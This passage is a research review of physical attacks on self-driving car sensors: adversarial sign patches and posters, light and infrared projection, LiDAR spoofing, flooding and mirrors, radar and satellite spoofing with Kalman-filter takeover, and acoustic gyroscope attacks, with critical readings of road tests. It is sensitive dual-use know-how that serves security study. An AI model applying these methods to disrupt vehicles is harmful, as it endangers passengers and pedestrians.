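A patch designed for a single photograph tends to fail on the road, because its apparent size, angle and lighting change as the car approaches. Researchers deal with this by simulating many views of the patch and optimising for all of them together, a method called expectation over transformation. For a hiding attack:

chosen pattern = the pattern with the lowest average detection score over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions

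The chosen pattern may not be the best for any single view, but it keeps working as the view changes. In *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Gupta and Passerone describe how Chen and colleagues used the method to alter stop signs, which a common object detector consistently misidentified.

Eykholt and colleagues measured the effect of motion in 2018. They put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a sign classifier misclassified it as a speed-limit sign in every laboratory image, but in only 84.8 per cent of video frames filmed from a moving car, just short of the 90 per cent that Zhang and colleagues require for high continuity. The classifier's task was also easy, since it only had to name the sign, and nothing in the car acted on its output.

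Later attacks are designed to look more natural and last longer. Gupta and Passerone describe AdvRoad, a printed poster that resembles an ordinary road surface but makes camera-based detectors report an object where there is none. Its designers tested it both digitally and physically. Another attack, SABER, uses objects placed in the surroundings and keeps degrading detection as the camera's viewpoint changes. Both attacks suggest that detectors rely heavily on the scene around an object, so an attacker does not always have to touch the car or sign.

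Even when an attack reliably makes a car misread a sign, it may do little harm. Zhang and colleagues found that such errors cause a dangerous manoeuvre only in particular situations, and a car's detailed map may already show a stop sign at the junction. Researchers have mostly demonstrated the attack on stop signs, where the danger is obvious. Some have since tried it on the sign recognition in commercial cars.

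Attackers can use light instead of printed patterns. A projector can cast a pattern onto a road or the back of a vehicle, and one attack, SLAP, uses short bursts of projection to evade anomaly detection software. The projection leaves no trace, but other light on the surface makes it fainter, so it works best in the dark. Sunlight can also be used in an attack. Hsiao and colleagues reflected it onto a 30 km/h sign with a mirror, and a classifier classified the sign as 80 km/h.

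Some attacks exploit differences between a camera and a human eye. Many cameras record an image row by row, so a lamp that lights a traffic sign and flickers too fast for people to notice may be on for some rows and off for others, which puts stripes across the sign in the image. Guo and colleagues used this effect in GhostStripe, which caused sign recognition to fail while the sign looked normal to people nearby. Camera chips also respond to infrared light, which people cannot see. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, infrared light produced false detections, misread traffic signals and errors in position. Tsuruoka and colleagues made patches that reflect a car's headlights back at it, so they affect the camera at night but are inconspicuous by day.

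A strong light or a laser can also distort the whole image, change the apparent colour of a traffic light or cause errors in distance estimates. The attacker has to keep the beam on a small lens that is usually moving, and the distortion affects large, detailed objects close to the car least. Drones are particularly vulnerable because many hold their position by tracking the ground with a downward-facing camera, and projected light can create false ground features that make them drift. This attack works mainly indoors or at low altitude.

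### False and missing objects in LiDAR

A false laser pulse passes for an echo only if it reaches the LiDAR at the right moment. Because many LiDAR units fire in a fixed pattern, an attacker who detects one pulse can predict later ones and place a false point closer to the car than the attacking laser is.

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Zhou and colleagues tested how much damage such points could do. Indoors, they injected about 100 false points into a 16-beam LiDAR, about 60 of them reliably, compared with 10 in earlier research. The points covered a sector only 8 degrees wide, whereas a real car a few metres ahead fills a wider sector and can return a thousand points or more. The researchers then added their points to recorded road scans and ran Apollo's detection software on the altered scans.

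Apollo detected no obstacle when the researchers replayed their false points, moved them to 100 different angles around the car or tried 100 random shapes. They succeeded only with a white-box attack, which used knowledge of how Apollo processes the points. Apollo divides the area around the car into a grid and summarises each cell by figures such as the number of points and their greatest height, from which a network estimates how likely the cell is to be part of an obstacle. The researchers searched for an arrangement of points that would push these estimates past Apollo's thresholds. A simple search often got stuck on a poor arrangement, so they started it from many different positions. With 60 points, the attack succeeded in about 75 per cent of trials on 300 scans from a 30-second drive in Sunnyvale, California. The false obstacle appeared 2 to 8 metres ahead, and Apollo labelled it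 a vehicle every time.

A small number of injected points was enough because the grid discards most of the height information. Apollo merged real reflections from the road surface into the false object. In one case, 20 injected points became an obstacle of 283 points.

When Cao and colleagues fed the altered scans into Apollo's simulator, the software decided to brake from 43 km/h to a stop within a second. In another scene, it kept the car stationary after a traffic light turned green. The simulator did not model the car's physics, so the experiment tested the software's decisions but not the car's actual braking. They acknowledged that they had not shown they could aim the attack at a car on the road. Other researchers later did so with a car travelling at 60 km/h.

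A year later, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, found a more general weakness that an attacker could exploit without knowing the model. LiDAR measures only the nearest surface in each direction, so a car partly hidden behind another returns few points. So does a distant car, because the beams spread out. Detectors have to learn to recognise both, but a car 6 metres ahead with nothing in front of it cannot return so few points.

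To test whether detectors had learned this rule, the researchers took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and 100 distant cars from real scans and moved them to 5 to 8 metres ahead, with nothing in the way. Three detectors that process the points in quite different ways all still detected every car, and their confidence almost always changed by less than 10 per cent.

An attacker can therefore copy a partly hidden car, which takes far fewer points than a whole one. With more than 60 points, the success rate exceeded 80 per cent on all three detectors. By comparison, Sun and colleagues used the 2019 method to make 20 patterns that fooled Apollo, but none fooled either of the other two detectors. As two of the detectors became more accurate during training, they also became easier to deceive, presumably because the training never penalised them for ignoring what should block the laser's path.

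Most of these trials again used recorded scans from KITTI, a public collection of driving data. Sun and colleagues also fired real pulses at a LiDAR in their laboratory, but describe those experiments as preliminary. The 80 per cent therefore measures how often a detector accepts suitable false points, and is weak evidence of how often an attacker could deliver them to a moving car. Some newer LiDAR units also vary or code their pulses, which makes it harder to predict when to fire a false one.

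### Mirrors and radio waves

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, deceived a LiDAR without any laser of their own. They put mirrors beside the road so that the car's own pulses bounced off a mirror, hit something else and returned by the same path. LiDAR assumes that light travels in a straight line, so it calculates:

apparent distance = distance from LiDAR to mirror + distance from mirror to object

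If the mirror is 6 metres away and reflects a wall 4 metres from it, the wall appears 10 metres away in the direction of the mirror, where there may be only empty road.

The team tested a whole vehicle, unlike most researchers in this field. Their car ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, and drove itself at 8 km/h towards a turn with mirrors at the corner. In every successful attack, the car stopped for the phantom. The detector's confidence that the phantom was a car rose from 65 to 74 per cent as the reflecting surface grew. The angle of the mirrors determined when the phantom appeared. In one arrangement the car stopped well before the turn, and in another it detected the phantom only a few metres away and braked abruptly in the middle of the turn.

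The same group hid a traffic cone 4 metres in front of the car by putting a mirror between them. Some of the redirected pulses struck the ground, so the software recorded clear road, which is more deceptive than a gap in the data. The cone disappeared at every mirror angle the researchers tried, but the car was stationary, so this test does not show that a moving car would have hit the cone. The researchers also simulated a collision, rather than causing one on the road, in which a following car hit a vehicle that had braked for a phantom obstacle.

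Of the attacks described here, this one is closest to how people interfere with robotaxis in the street. It is cheap, requires no knowledge of the software, and lets the attacker leave before the car arrives. The mirrors stay behind as evidence, though an investigator might mistake their effect for an accidental reflection from a window. The main limitation is that the detector relied on LiDAR alone. A camera would not normally show a car where the phantom was, and Yahia and colleagues suggest comparing the output of the two sensors.

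Radio waves can reach parts of a LiDAR that light cannot, because the wires and circuit tracks inside any electronic device act as small, unintended antennas. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, aimed radio signals at five commercial LiDAR units and caused distance errors of up to 10 centimetres, missing objects, false points and a complete shutdown. On one unit they injected more than 16,000 false points, compared with fewer than 3,000 in the best laser attack on the same model. From 5 metres away, they could hide an object without aiming precisely.

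The shutdown attack exploits a safety feature. A LiDAR monitors its own temperature, voltage and motor, and switches itself off if it detects a serious fault, partly because a laser stuck in one position could injure somebody's eyes. False readings from these monitors can trigger the same response. On the two models that Jin and colleagues shut down, the unit stayed off after the attack until somebody restarted it. In a robotaxi, that would probably lead to a minimal-risk stop. The attacker has to know which LiDAR the car uses and will usually need a similar unit to practise on. Jin and colleagues also ran trials with moving equipment, but describe these as feasibility tests.

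### Radar

Radar works out distance from the gap between the outgoing and returning frequencies. If the outgoing frequency rises at a rate *S* and *c* is the speed of light, an object at a distance *d* produces:

frequency difference = *S* × 2*d*/*c*

An attacker who transmits a copy of the radar's wave can create a false object and change its apparent distance by changing the copy's timing. Each extra delay of 100 nanoseconds makes the object appear 15 metres further away. The radar calculates speed from small changes between successive waves, so an attacker who controls those changes can also make the false object appear to approach.

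Researchers have used this principle to create false objects, make real ones appear elsewhere and change the direction an echo seems to come from. According to Zhang and colleagues, a passive tag made of specially structured material can also create or hide a detection without a transmitter. An attacker who uses a transmitter to hide an object has to saturate the radar with a strong signal, which fades with distance.

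The attacker's copy has to match the radar's own wave closely. Some researchers assume that the attacker already knows the wave's properties (a white-box attack). Others estimate them by listening to the radar and then predict its next transmissions, which leaves more room for error. To make a false object move smoothly, the attacker has to send a correct signal in every frame, and to give it a false direction, the attacker has to control the angle precisely. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, a false radar object leads to braking only if the vehicle relies on radar alone. That could matter for driver-assistance functions such as automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings, but it matters less for a robotaxi that can check the same area with LiDAR and cameras.

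### Taking over a position estimate

Software can easily reject a counterfeit satellite signal that suddenly places a car in another street, so a more careful attacker takes over gradually. The attacker first matches the counterfeit to the real signals in timing and frequency, so that the receiver's calculated position does not change. The attacker then strengthens the counterfeit until the receiver follows it, and starts to move the calculated position away from the true one. Researchers have used false signals to mislead the navigation of smartphones, drones, yachts and cars.

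Engineers had expected sensor fusion to defeat satellite spoofing, because readings from the inertial sensor and LiDAR would outweigh those from one false source. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, tested this on Apollo's positioning software, which Baidu had already used in robotaxis. The software was normally accurate to about 5 centimetres.

Fusion protected the car most of the time. The researchers first looked for the largest error that spoofing could cause at each moment in a recorded drive. In 71 per cent of cases it was under 50 centimetres, while a car on a local road must deviate by roughly 90 centimetres to leave the road and 2.4 metres to enter the opposite lane. But in a few cases the error grew exponentially and passed 2 metres, because the software had begun to rely on the false signal and reject the true ones.

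The cause lies in how a Kalman filter sets the weight *K* that it gives to a new measurement. In one dimension:

*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* measures the filter's uncertainty about its own estimate, and *R* the uncertainty of the measurement. If the filter is confident, *P* is small and a false measurement moves the estimate only a little. The filter also discards a measurement if the residual, its difference from the prediction, is too large. A common rule is to discard it when:

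residual² / (*P* + *R*) > 3.841

The greater the filter's estimated uncertainty, the larger the discrepancy it accepts. In an invented example, the satellite and LiDAR measurements each have a typical error of 5 centimetres. If the filter's own estimate has the same typical error, it rejects any satellite position more than about 14 centimetres away. If that error has grown to 50 centimetres, the filter accepts a false position 98 centimetres away and moves its estimate almost the whole distance, because *K* is now about 0.99. The update also lowers the filter's estimated uncertainty, so when the next true LiDAR position arrives, nearly a metre from the estimate, the filter rejects it as an error.

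Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. Sensor noise and small inaccuracies in the algorithms make the filter uncertain at moments that the attacker cannot choose. The attacker in their method, FusionRipper, therefore starts with a small false shift in position and monitors how the car responds. When the car begins to follow, the attacker moves the false position away faster and faster. In tests on six recorded drives, with up to two minutes for each attack, the best settings shifted the position estimate far enough to send a car off the road in at least 97 per cent of attempts and into the opposite lane in at least 91.3 per cent. Successful attacks took under 35 seconds on average.

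Those rates apply only if the attacker has found the best settings for the drive. When the researchers chose the settings in advance, by a procedure that took up to half a day, the average success rate fell to 84.2 per cent for forcing the car off the road and 80.7 per cent for moving it into the opposite lane. The attacker must also follow the car while transmitting and track its true position closely. The researchers tested the attack on recorded data rather than a moving car. The attack is much more plausible for somebody with a specific target than for a prankster, because it is hard to follow a car with many cameras closely without being noticed.

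In an experiment on recorded traffic data, Zhang and colleagues introduced an error of less than a metre into a self-driving car's position. The car's software then predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car, although the sensors had detected that vehicle correctly.

LiDAR can locate a vehicle without satellites by matching each scan to a map or to earlier scans. The matching needs surfaces that face in different directions. In a long, straight tunnel, the walls show the vehicle's position from side to side but give little indication of how far along the tunnel it is. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, developed a score that shows where a route has this weakness and which points the matching depends on most. An attacker can then corrupt just the sector of the scan that contains those points. On a route lined with buildings, the useful points lie all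 around the vehicle, and the rest of the scan usually corrects the error.

In simulation, an attack that removed points caused an average error of 14.1 metres at the location chosen with the score, but 1.1 metres at random locations. The researchers then attacked a real ground vehicle outdoors with a laser that tracked it from up to 50 metres away. Three common positioning algorithms were off by 4.2 to 8.4 metres when the laser removed points, and by 2.8 to 4.8 metres when it added a false wall. According to figures that Nagata and colleagues cite, an error of 0.29 metres is enough for a car to touch the lane line on a local road.

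Outdoors, removal worked better than false walls, the reverse of the simulation result. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of synchronising the laser, which could add points to only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 layers. Attacks tested only in simulation may therefore perform differently on real equipment.

SLAMSpoof also tested its attack under conditions that favoured the attacker. The vehicle estimated its position from LiDAR alone, without satellite navigation or an inertial sensor as a cross-check. The researchers limited the LiDAR's range to 50 metres, which left fewer distant surfaces to match, and assumed that the vehicle followed a fixed route known to the attacker. That assumption suits an autonomous shuttle better than a robotaxi. The measured errors are in the estimated position, so they do not show how far a complete self-driving car would have strayed before another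 check stopped it.

### Sound and inertial sensors

An inertial sensor contains tiny masses on microscopic springs. When the vehicle moves, the masses lag behind, and the chip measures their displacement. Each mass has a resonant frequency, at which small, regular pushes build up a large movement. Sound at that frequency shakes the mass, and the chip registers motion that has not occurred. Because the chip takes readings at intervals, a very fast vibration can look like slow, steady rotation, just as the spokes of a wheel can seem to turn slowly on film.

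When a drone's gyroscope registers a rotation that is not happening, the flight controller can immediately make the drone rotate by trying to correct it. Son and colleagues, at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, tested 15 types of gyroscope chip in 2015 and found resonant frequencies in seven. They then played sound at two drones that carried vulnerable chips. One lost control and crashed in all 20 trials, but the other did not crash.

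Distance makes acoustic attacks difficult outside a laboratory. Sound pressure from a small source is inversely proportional to distance, so at 10 metres it is a tenth of what it was at 1 metre. Zhang and colleagues conclude that acoustic attacks need precise alignment and close proximity, and that background noise, the sensor's mounting and the material around it all affect the result. An attacker on the ground would have to deal with all of this while the drone flew past. If the attack succeeded, the flight log would probably resemble that of a drone with a broken gyroscope, which would help the attacker remain unidentified.

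Resonance can also affect cameras. Many have a stabiliser that uses inertial sensors to compensate for shaking, and false motion readings from these sensors make it blur the image. Zhu and colleagues combined this effect with a printed patch that did nothing until sound disturbed the camera. An attacker could leave such a patch in place and trigger it only for a chosen vehicle. Other researchers have disturbed inertial sensors with radio interference in their wiring, or with powerful laser pulses that make the chip vibrate, although the laser method has worked only in the laboratory.

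### Sensor fusion as a defence and as a target

Cao, Sun and Yahia, each with colleagues, tested detectors that used only LiDAR. This is typical, since only 4 of the 59 detection and positioning attacks that Zhang and colleagues counted had been tested against sensor fusion. Many attacks would probably succeed less often against a car that also has cameras and radar than they did in the published tests, but nobody can say how much less often without testing such a car.

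Shen and colleagues showed that sensor fusion can fail at particular moments, and Khan and colleagues later argued that fusion is itself a target. They reviewed 48 studies and found that most dealt with a single sensor, while few examined the software that combines data from several. If an attacker can predict how that software resolves conflicting readings, it may accept a false object with more confidence than any one sensor's data would justify.

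In their frustum attack, Hallyburton and colleagues altered only the LiDAR data, yet deceived several systems that combined LiDAR with a camera. A camera measures an object's direction well but its distance poorly. If an attacker adds false LiDAR points along the same line of sight as a real car, but at a different distance, the camera image still seems to confirm them. Other researchers have designed physical objects with shapes that both sensors fail to detect. Such an object needs no synchronised equipment, but its designers usually have to optimise it for particular models and viewing angles.

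Fusion also depends on timing. In another experiment on recorded data, Zhang and colleagues used software to delay the LiDAR scans by one second before combining them with the camera images. The detector then put some objects in the wrong place and missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. Earlier attacks have slowed camera or LiDAR processing by overloading it with false detections, in some cases for more than 8 seconds. However, a vehicle that checked the age of its data might notice the delay and stop.

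In a digital simulation, Khan and colleagues combined infrared light aimed at a camera with false LiDAR points, so that both sensors would detect the same nonexistent object. The result supports the argument that two consistent errors can defeat a system built to catch one. Khan and colleagues call the threat practical, but the simulation does not show that anyone could produce both errors at the same place and time on a moving car. If each half of the attack worked in 80 per cent of frames, independently of the other, both would work in only 64 per cent.

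## Road tests on complete and commercial vehicles

Researchers who test a commercial car usually cannot inspect its software, and often they can observe only what appears on the dashboard. They also cannot leave out the car's tracking, memory and rules, as they can in a laboratory. Few researchers have run such tests, and the results differ sharply between studies.

### Two demonstrations from 2019

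In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a car-electronics company, altered speed-limit signs so that a car would read a different number. They did not name the car, and because they had no access to its software, they designed the signs using their own classifiers. They believed they were the first to fool a commercial recognition system with altered objects on the road.

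The researchers began with about 1,500 designs, which they displayed on a television screen and photographed from many angles. About 100 of these fooled a second classifier in more than 90 per cent of the views. They printed a selection, placed them around a test track in Israel's Negev desert and drove past at 30 to 70 km/h.

About 40 per cent of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that worked did so on almost every lap. The figure includes signs that froze the recognition system for about a minute, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain. It excludes signs that the car ignored, although missing a speed limit is also an error. The printed signs had been heavily selected, so the 40 per cent does not apply to altered signs in general, but it does show that a patient attacker could find one that worked. A person drove the car throughout while the researchers recorded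 what the system recognised.

In the other demonstration, reported in Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), stickers on the road led a Tesla Model S into the lane for oncoming traffic while Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was steering. According to the defence news site C4ISRNET, the stickers were small and the test apparently took place on a closed course. The report's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, states that the researchers had full administrative access to the Autopilot computer, so this was not a black-box attack.

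The same year, Morgulis and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated the false lane in real driving conditions. In *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021) later tested false lane markings on a Tesla steering itself through a junction, and the car followed the markings into oncoming traffic.

Tesla replied to Tencent Keen Security Lab that the lane test was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to. This answer was reasonable for a car with an attentive driver, but it does not apply to a robotaxi. Tesla added that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in the report.

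### Published sign attacks on four commercial cars

Each of these demonstrations used a single car, so they could not show how widely such attacks would work. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. They listed five candidates, from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they tested or how each performed.

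Wang and colleagues chose the three hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that had already worked on printed signs against models other than those used to design them. The code was not public, so they rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original designers. In laboratory checks, two of the rebuilt attacks succeeded about as often as the originals and the third succeeded more often. They made two versions of each attack, each using a different common object detector. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, including one that did both. This gave five functions to attack and 30 combinations of function and attack version.

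The researchers drove each car past each sign three times, at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display a stop sign before reaching it, or a speed limit when passing the sign.

The cars displayed every unaltered sign. Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect on any pass, so the overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. The other two worked on all three passes. Both defeated the stop-sign function of the same car, which still recognised speed limits correctly under every attack.

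The published success rates did not predict which attack would work best. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8 per cent, and its designers had reported success against an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four models. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9 per cent, yet one version of it was one of the two that worked every time.

The gap between 6.67 and 51.6 per cent arises partly because the studies measured success differently. The original papers mostly averaged it over video frames, whereas Wang and colleagues scored each whole pass as a success or a failure. Three passes per combination are also few, although all three always had the same outcome. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems high, because it counts every car sold by the five candidate brands, including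 the one they did not test, and assumes that each brand uses the same system throughout its range.

These results are discouraging for an attacker who puts a patch on a stop sign and waits for any car to come along. They are less reassuring for a robotaxi company, because its cars mostly run the same software on the same sensors, so a patch that worked on one would probably work on many.

### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

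Wang and colleagues propose that the attacks failed partly because many cars store a sign once they have detected it. To test this, they showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four models still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and cleared it only when they passed that spot. Ordinary object tracking keeps an object for at most about three seconds after it disappears.

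Sign memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. To hide a sign, the attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, because one detection is enough to store it. To make a false sign appear, the attacker has to succeed only once. Suppose that there are five such moments and that the attack has a 50 per cent chance at each, independently of the others:

hiding succeeds: 0.5⁵ = 3.1 per cent

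appearing succeeds: 1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9 per cent

Averaged over frames, both attacks would have scored 50 per cent.

The paper's own model is more flexible. It divides the approach to the sign into *n* equal stretches and uses the attack's measured success rate, *f*, in each one. It also calculates the number of detection moments, *m*, instead of assuming it:

*m* = *d* / (*v* × *t*)

hiding = (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ)^(*m*/*n*)

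appearing = 1 − [(1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₙ)]^(*m*/*n*)

Here *d* is the distance from which the car would normally detect the sign, *v* is its speed and *t* is the time it needs to store a detection. With a success rate of 50 per cent everywhere and *m* equal to 5, the formulas give the same answers as the simple calculation. With real measurements, one weak stretch can ruin a hiding attack. Wang and colleagues applied their model to the three attacks on the research detectors for which they were originally designed, at speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour:

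| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Success in the weakest stretch | Estimated success with sign memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0%, at 5–10 m | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6%, at 5–10 m | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1%, at 15–20 m | 5.2% |

These are white-box results. On six detectors the attacks were not designed for, their average success rate fell from 39.1 per cent of frames to an estimated 12.6 per cent with sign memory, and the lower figure is closer to what happened on the car park roof. SIB also has an appearing version, with a modelled success rate of 64.2 per cent on the same six detectors, compared with 12.4 per cent for the hiding version.

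Both calculations treat the stretches as independent, which is doubtful. Whether a patch works tends to depend on how well it suits the particular detector, so it tends to keep working or keep failing as the car approaches. That would fit the all-or-nothing results on the commercial cars. If the outcome were the same on every stretch, an attack with a 50 per cent chance of success on the first would have a 50 per cent chance overall, whether it was hiding a sign or creating one. The real gap between the two kinds of attack is therefore probably smaller than the gap between 3.1 and 96.9 per cent.

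Sign memory also cannot be the whole explanation. The one car without it resisted all six attacks the researchers tried on it, while the car that missed its stop signs has sign memory. Wang and colleagues call sign memory only one possible major factor, and four cars are too few to separate its effect from that of a better detector.

The slow test speed probably mattered too, since in the model a slower car has more chances to detect the sign. A sign detectable from 50 metres is in view for about 22 seconds at 5 miles per hour, but for less than 4 seconds at 30. If a patch had a 90 per cent chance of hiding the sign in each second, the formula would put its chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach at about 9 per cent at the lower speed and 68 per cent at the higher one. The researchers kept to the car park's speed limit for safety, which may have made hiding the sign look harder than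 it would be on a road.

### Making a false sign appear

Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the commercial cars, so their prediction that appearing attacks would do better remained untested. Two of them then tested it with other researchers. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce posters that look like street art or advertising but that a detector recognises as a traffic sign.

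The researchers drove two production cars from leading brands past the posters, ten times for each arrangement, and moved each car away between passes to clear its memory. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97 per cent of passes. They had designed the posters using a public detector, without access to either car's software. The result fits the prediction but does not isolate the effect of memory, because these posters were also better than earlier ones at fooling detectors.

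A car that shows a false sign on its display will not necessarily brake for it. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in a driving simulator, where the car stopped for their false stop sign in all ten trials and for older designs in none. The simulated car detected the older designs only at close range, too late to affect its decision. One detection may therefore be enough for a car to store a false sign, but it has to come early enough for the car to act on it.

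The posters were also more conspicuous than the researchers wanted. Of the 121 people they surveyed, only 21 per cent took the images for real signs, but fewer than half (41 per cent) thought them likely to appear in daily life. A passer-by might notice something odd without knowing what it was for.

### Hiding a pedestrian from a LiDAR at 60 km/h

Before 2025, researchers had attacked LiDAR on moving vehicles only at 5 km/h or less and from no more than 15 metres away. Aiming was the main obstacle. At 100 metres, an error of one degree makes the beam miss by about 1.7 metres, and a LiDAR is too small for an ordinary camera to pick out reliably even at 10 metres. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues in February 2025, describes roadside equipment that overcame this by tracking the infrared light a LiDAR must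 emit to work. The equipment could stay aimed at a car approaching at 60 km/h from 110 metres away.

The researchers tested the attack on a private road. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards a pedestrian who, for safety, stood 2 metres to the side of the lane. The attack flooded the LiDAR with strong pulses so that it lost the real echoes from the pedestrian. The researchers made four runs at each of six speeds and ran an object detector on the LiDAR data.

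Under attack at 60 km/h, the detector missed the pedestrian every time beyond 30 metres, in 96 per cent of measurements between 20 and 30 metres and in 85 per cent at closer range. Without the attack, it found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 metres, so the attack caused the misses in that range. The attack was no less effective at higher speeds.

Sato and colleagues emphasise the result at 20 metres because a car needs about that distance to brake to a stop from 60 km/h, not counting reaction time. If the software took half a second to respond, the car would travel another 8 metres before braking. A car at that speed therefore could not stop in time for a pedestrian who stays hidden until it is 20 metres away.

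The percentages are based on few measurements. A car at 60 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.6 seconds, so a LiDAR that scans ten times a second would record about six scans in each 10-metre stretch, or 24 over four runs. On that basis, 96 per cent means that the detector missed the pedestrian in about 23 of the 24 scans. The test measured only detection, using data from one sensor. No software was driving the car, so the test could not show whether the attack would prevent automatic braking.

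### How newer LiDARs resisted

Many newer LiDARs have at least one of two features that make them harder to deceive. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another, not for security.

Timing randomisation varies when the LiDAR fires and works well against appearing attacks. Sato and colleagues created a false wall in front of a car travelling at 60 km/h, with about 1,000 points when it was 20 to 30 metres away, but they used an older LiDAR that fires in a fixed pattern. Randomisation does not prevent flooding, because flooding does not depend on predicting each pulse.

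Pulse fingerprinting checks whether an echo belongs to the LiDAR's own pulse. Manufacturers do not publish the details, but measurements suggest that the LiDAR sends pulses in pairs, varies the gap within each pair at random and accepts only echoes with the same gap. A flood of false pulses will sometimes match by chance, and denser floods match more often, but a laser that fires too fast overheats and weakens. Because of this limit, an earlier flooding attack affected at most about a fifth of the points on two LiDARs with fingerprinting. The same attack got past a weaker form of fingerprinting on a third model.

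Sato and colleagues avoided the overheating by firing only while the LiDAR was scanning the object they wanted to hide. In stationary tests, they removed at least 96 per cent of the points in a sector wide enough to contain a pedestrian. Manufacturers could make the fingerprint more complex, but the extra pulses would either need more laser power, which eye-safety limits restrict, or shorten the LiDAR's range.

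The new attack did less well against a moving car. At 60 km/h, against a LiDAR with fingerprinting, it succeeded every time beyond 40 metres, in 87 per cent of measurements between 30 and 40 metres, and in only 50 per cent between 20 and 30 metres. Even without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian in only 49 per cent of measurements in that last range. If success means that the detector missed the pedestrian, the attack added almost nothing at the distance where the car would have to brake. The study's headline figure of at least 96 per cent comes from a LiDAR that the researchers did not identify as having fingerprinting.

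Sato and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to their own receiver, which missed the LiDAR's light on some scans, and they expect better equipment to fix this. That is plausible, but they have not shown it on the road. The evidence so far is that fingerprinting made the attack considerably harder but not impossible.

### A crash at walking pace

In a separate test, software did control the vehicle. The researchers used a small development vehicle running Autoware, the open-source driving system that Yahia and colleagues later deceived with mirrors. An inflatable dummy the size of a sports utility vehicle blocked its path. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short when there was no attack, but during the attack the software did not detect the dummy and the vehicle drove into it.

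The researchers limited the vehicle to 5 km/h in one trial to avoid damaging the facilities. In another trial, at up to 15 km/h, they created a false wall, and the vehicle stopped in front of it and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. They do not give a success rate for these trials.

This was a closed-loop test: the attack altered the sensor data, the software acted on that data, and the vehicle's movement changed what the sensor recorded next. It therefore showed a physical consequence, which the 60 km/h test did not. But the vehicle was easier to deceive than a robotaxi would be, because it had an older LiDAR without the newer protections and its software used a simple rule to group nearby points into obstacles. Sato and colleagues think a crash at higher speed is very likely feasible. They infer this from a fast test in which nothing braked and a slow test on different equipment.

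### Weighing the two studies

Wang and colleagues found that attacks mostly succeeded far less often on real cars than published rates had indicated, while Sato and colleagues achieved at speed what earlier researchers had managed only in slow, short-range tests. These results are compatible because the attackers knew different amounts about their targets. Wang's team tested existing patches on systems it could not inspect, whereas Sato's team built equipment for the job, chose the LiDAR and the detector, and knew the sensor's height in advance. Together, the studies suggest that an attack copied from a paper will usually fail on an unfamiliar car, while a skilled team preparing for a particular sensor can do much better than older experiments implied.

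The 6.67 per cent and 96 per cent figures are not directly comparable. The first is the share of passes on which a complete commercial function failed, and the second is the share of measurements in which a detector, working on data from one LiDAR, missed a pedestrian. The miss rate might well be lower in a whole vehicle, for much the same reason that sign memory defeats hiding attacks. If each of six scans has a 96 per cent chance of missing the pedestrian, independently of the others, there is a 22 per cent chance that at least one will detect the pedestrian. Whether one detection would make a car brake depends on its tracking software, which the 60 km/h test did not include.

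The tests also suggest that different methods suit different attackers. A patch or a poster suits an anonymous attacker, but it is unreliable unless tested on the right car first. The LiDAR equipment cost nearly 14,000 dollars by the researchers' figures, including general laboratory instruments. It has to stand beside a flat, straight road while the target approaches, so a robotaxi's cameras might film it.

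### Tests published in 2026

*MirrorDrift* (2026) describes a simpler way to get round pulse fingerprinting, in which a moving mirror sends a LiDAR's own light along a false path. The returning pulse carries the correct fingerprint because it came from the LiDAR itself. With one of the fingerprinting LiDAR models that Sato and colleagues had used, the attack caused errors of up to 6.03 metres in the position calculated by three LiDAR-based algorithms. As in the SLAMSpoof experiments, the error was in the position estimate alone.

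In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attackers tried to steer a vehicle, not just confuse it. They showed a sequence of patterns to the camera of a physical test vehicle that was instructed to drive straight ahead. Its steering changed direction with the patterns, and it completed the attackers' whole sequence in both environments they tried. Like the Autoware crash, this happened on an experimental platform, so it shows that the method can work outside a simulation but gives little evidence of how often it would work on a commercial car.

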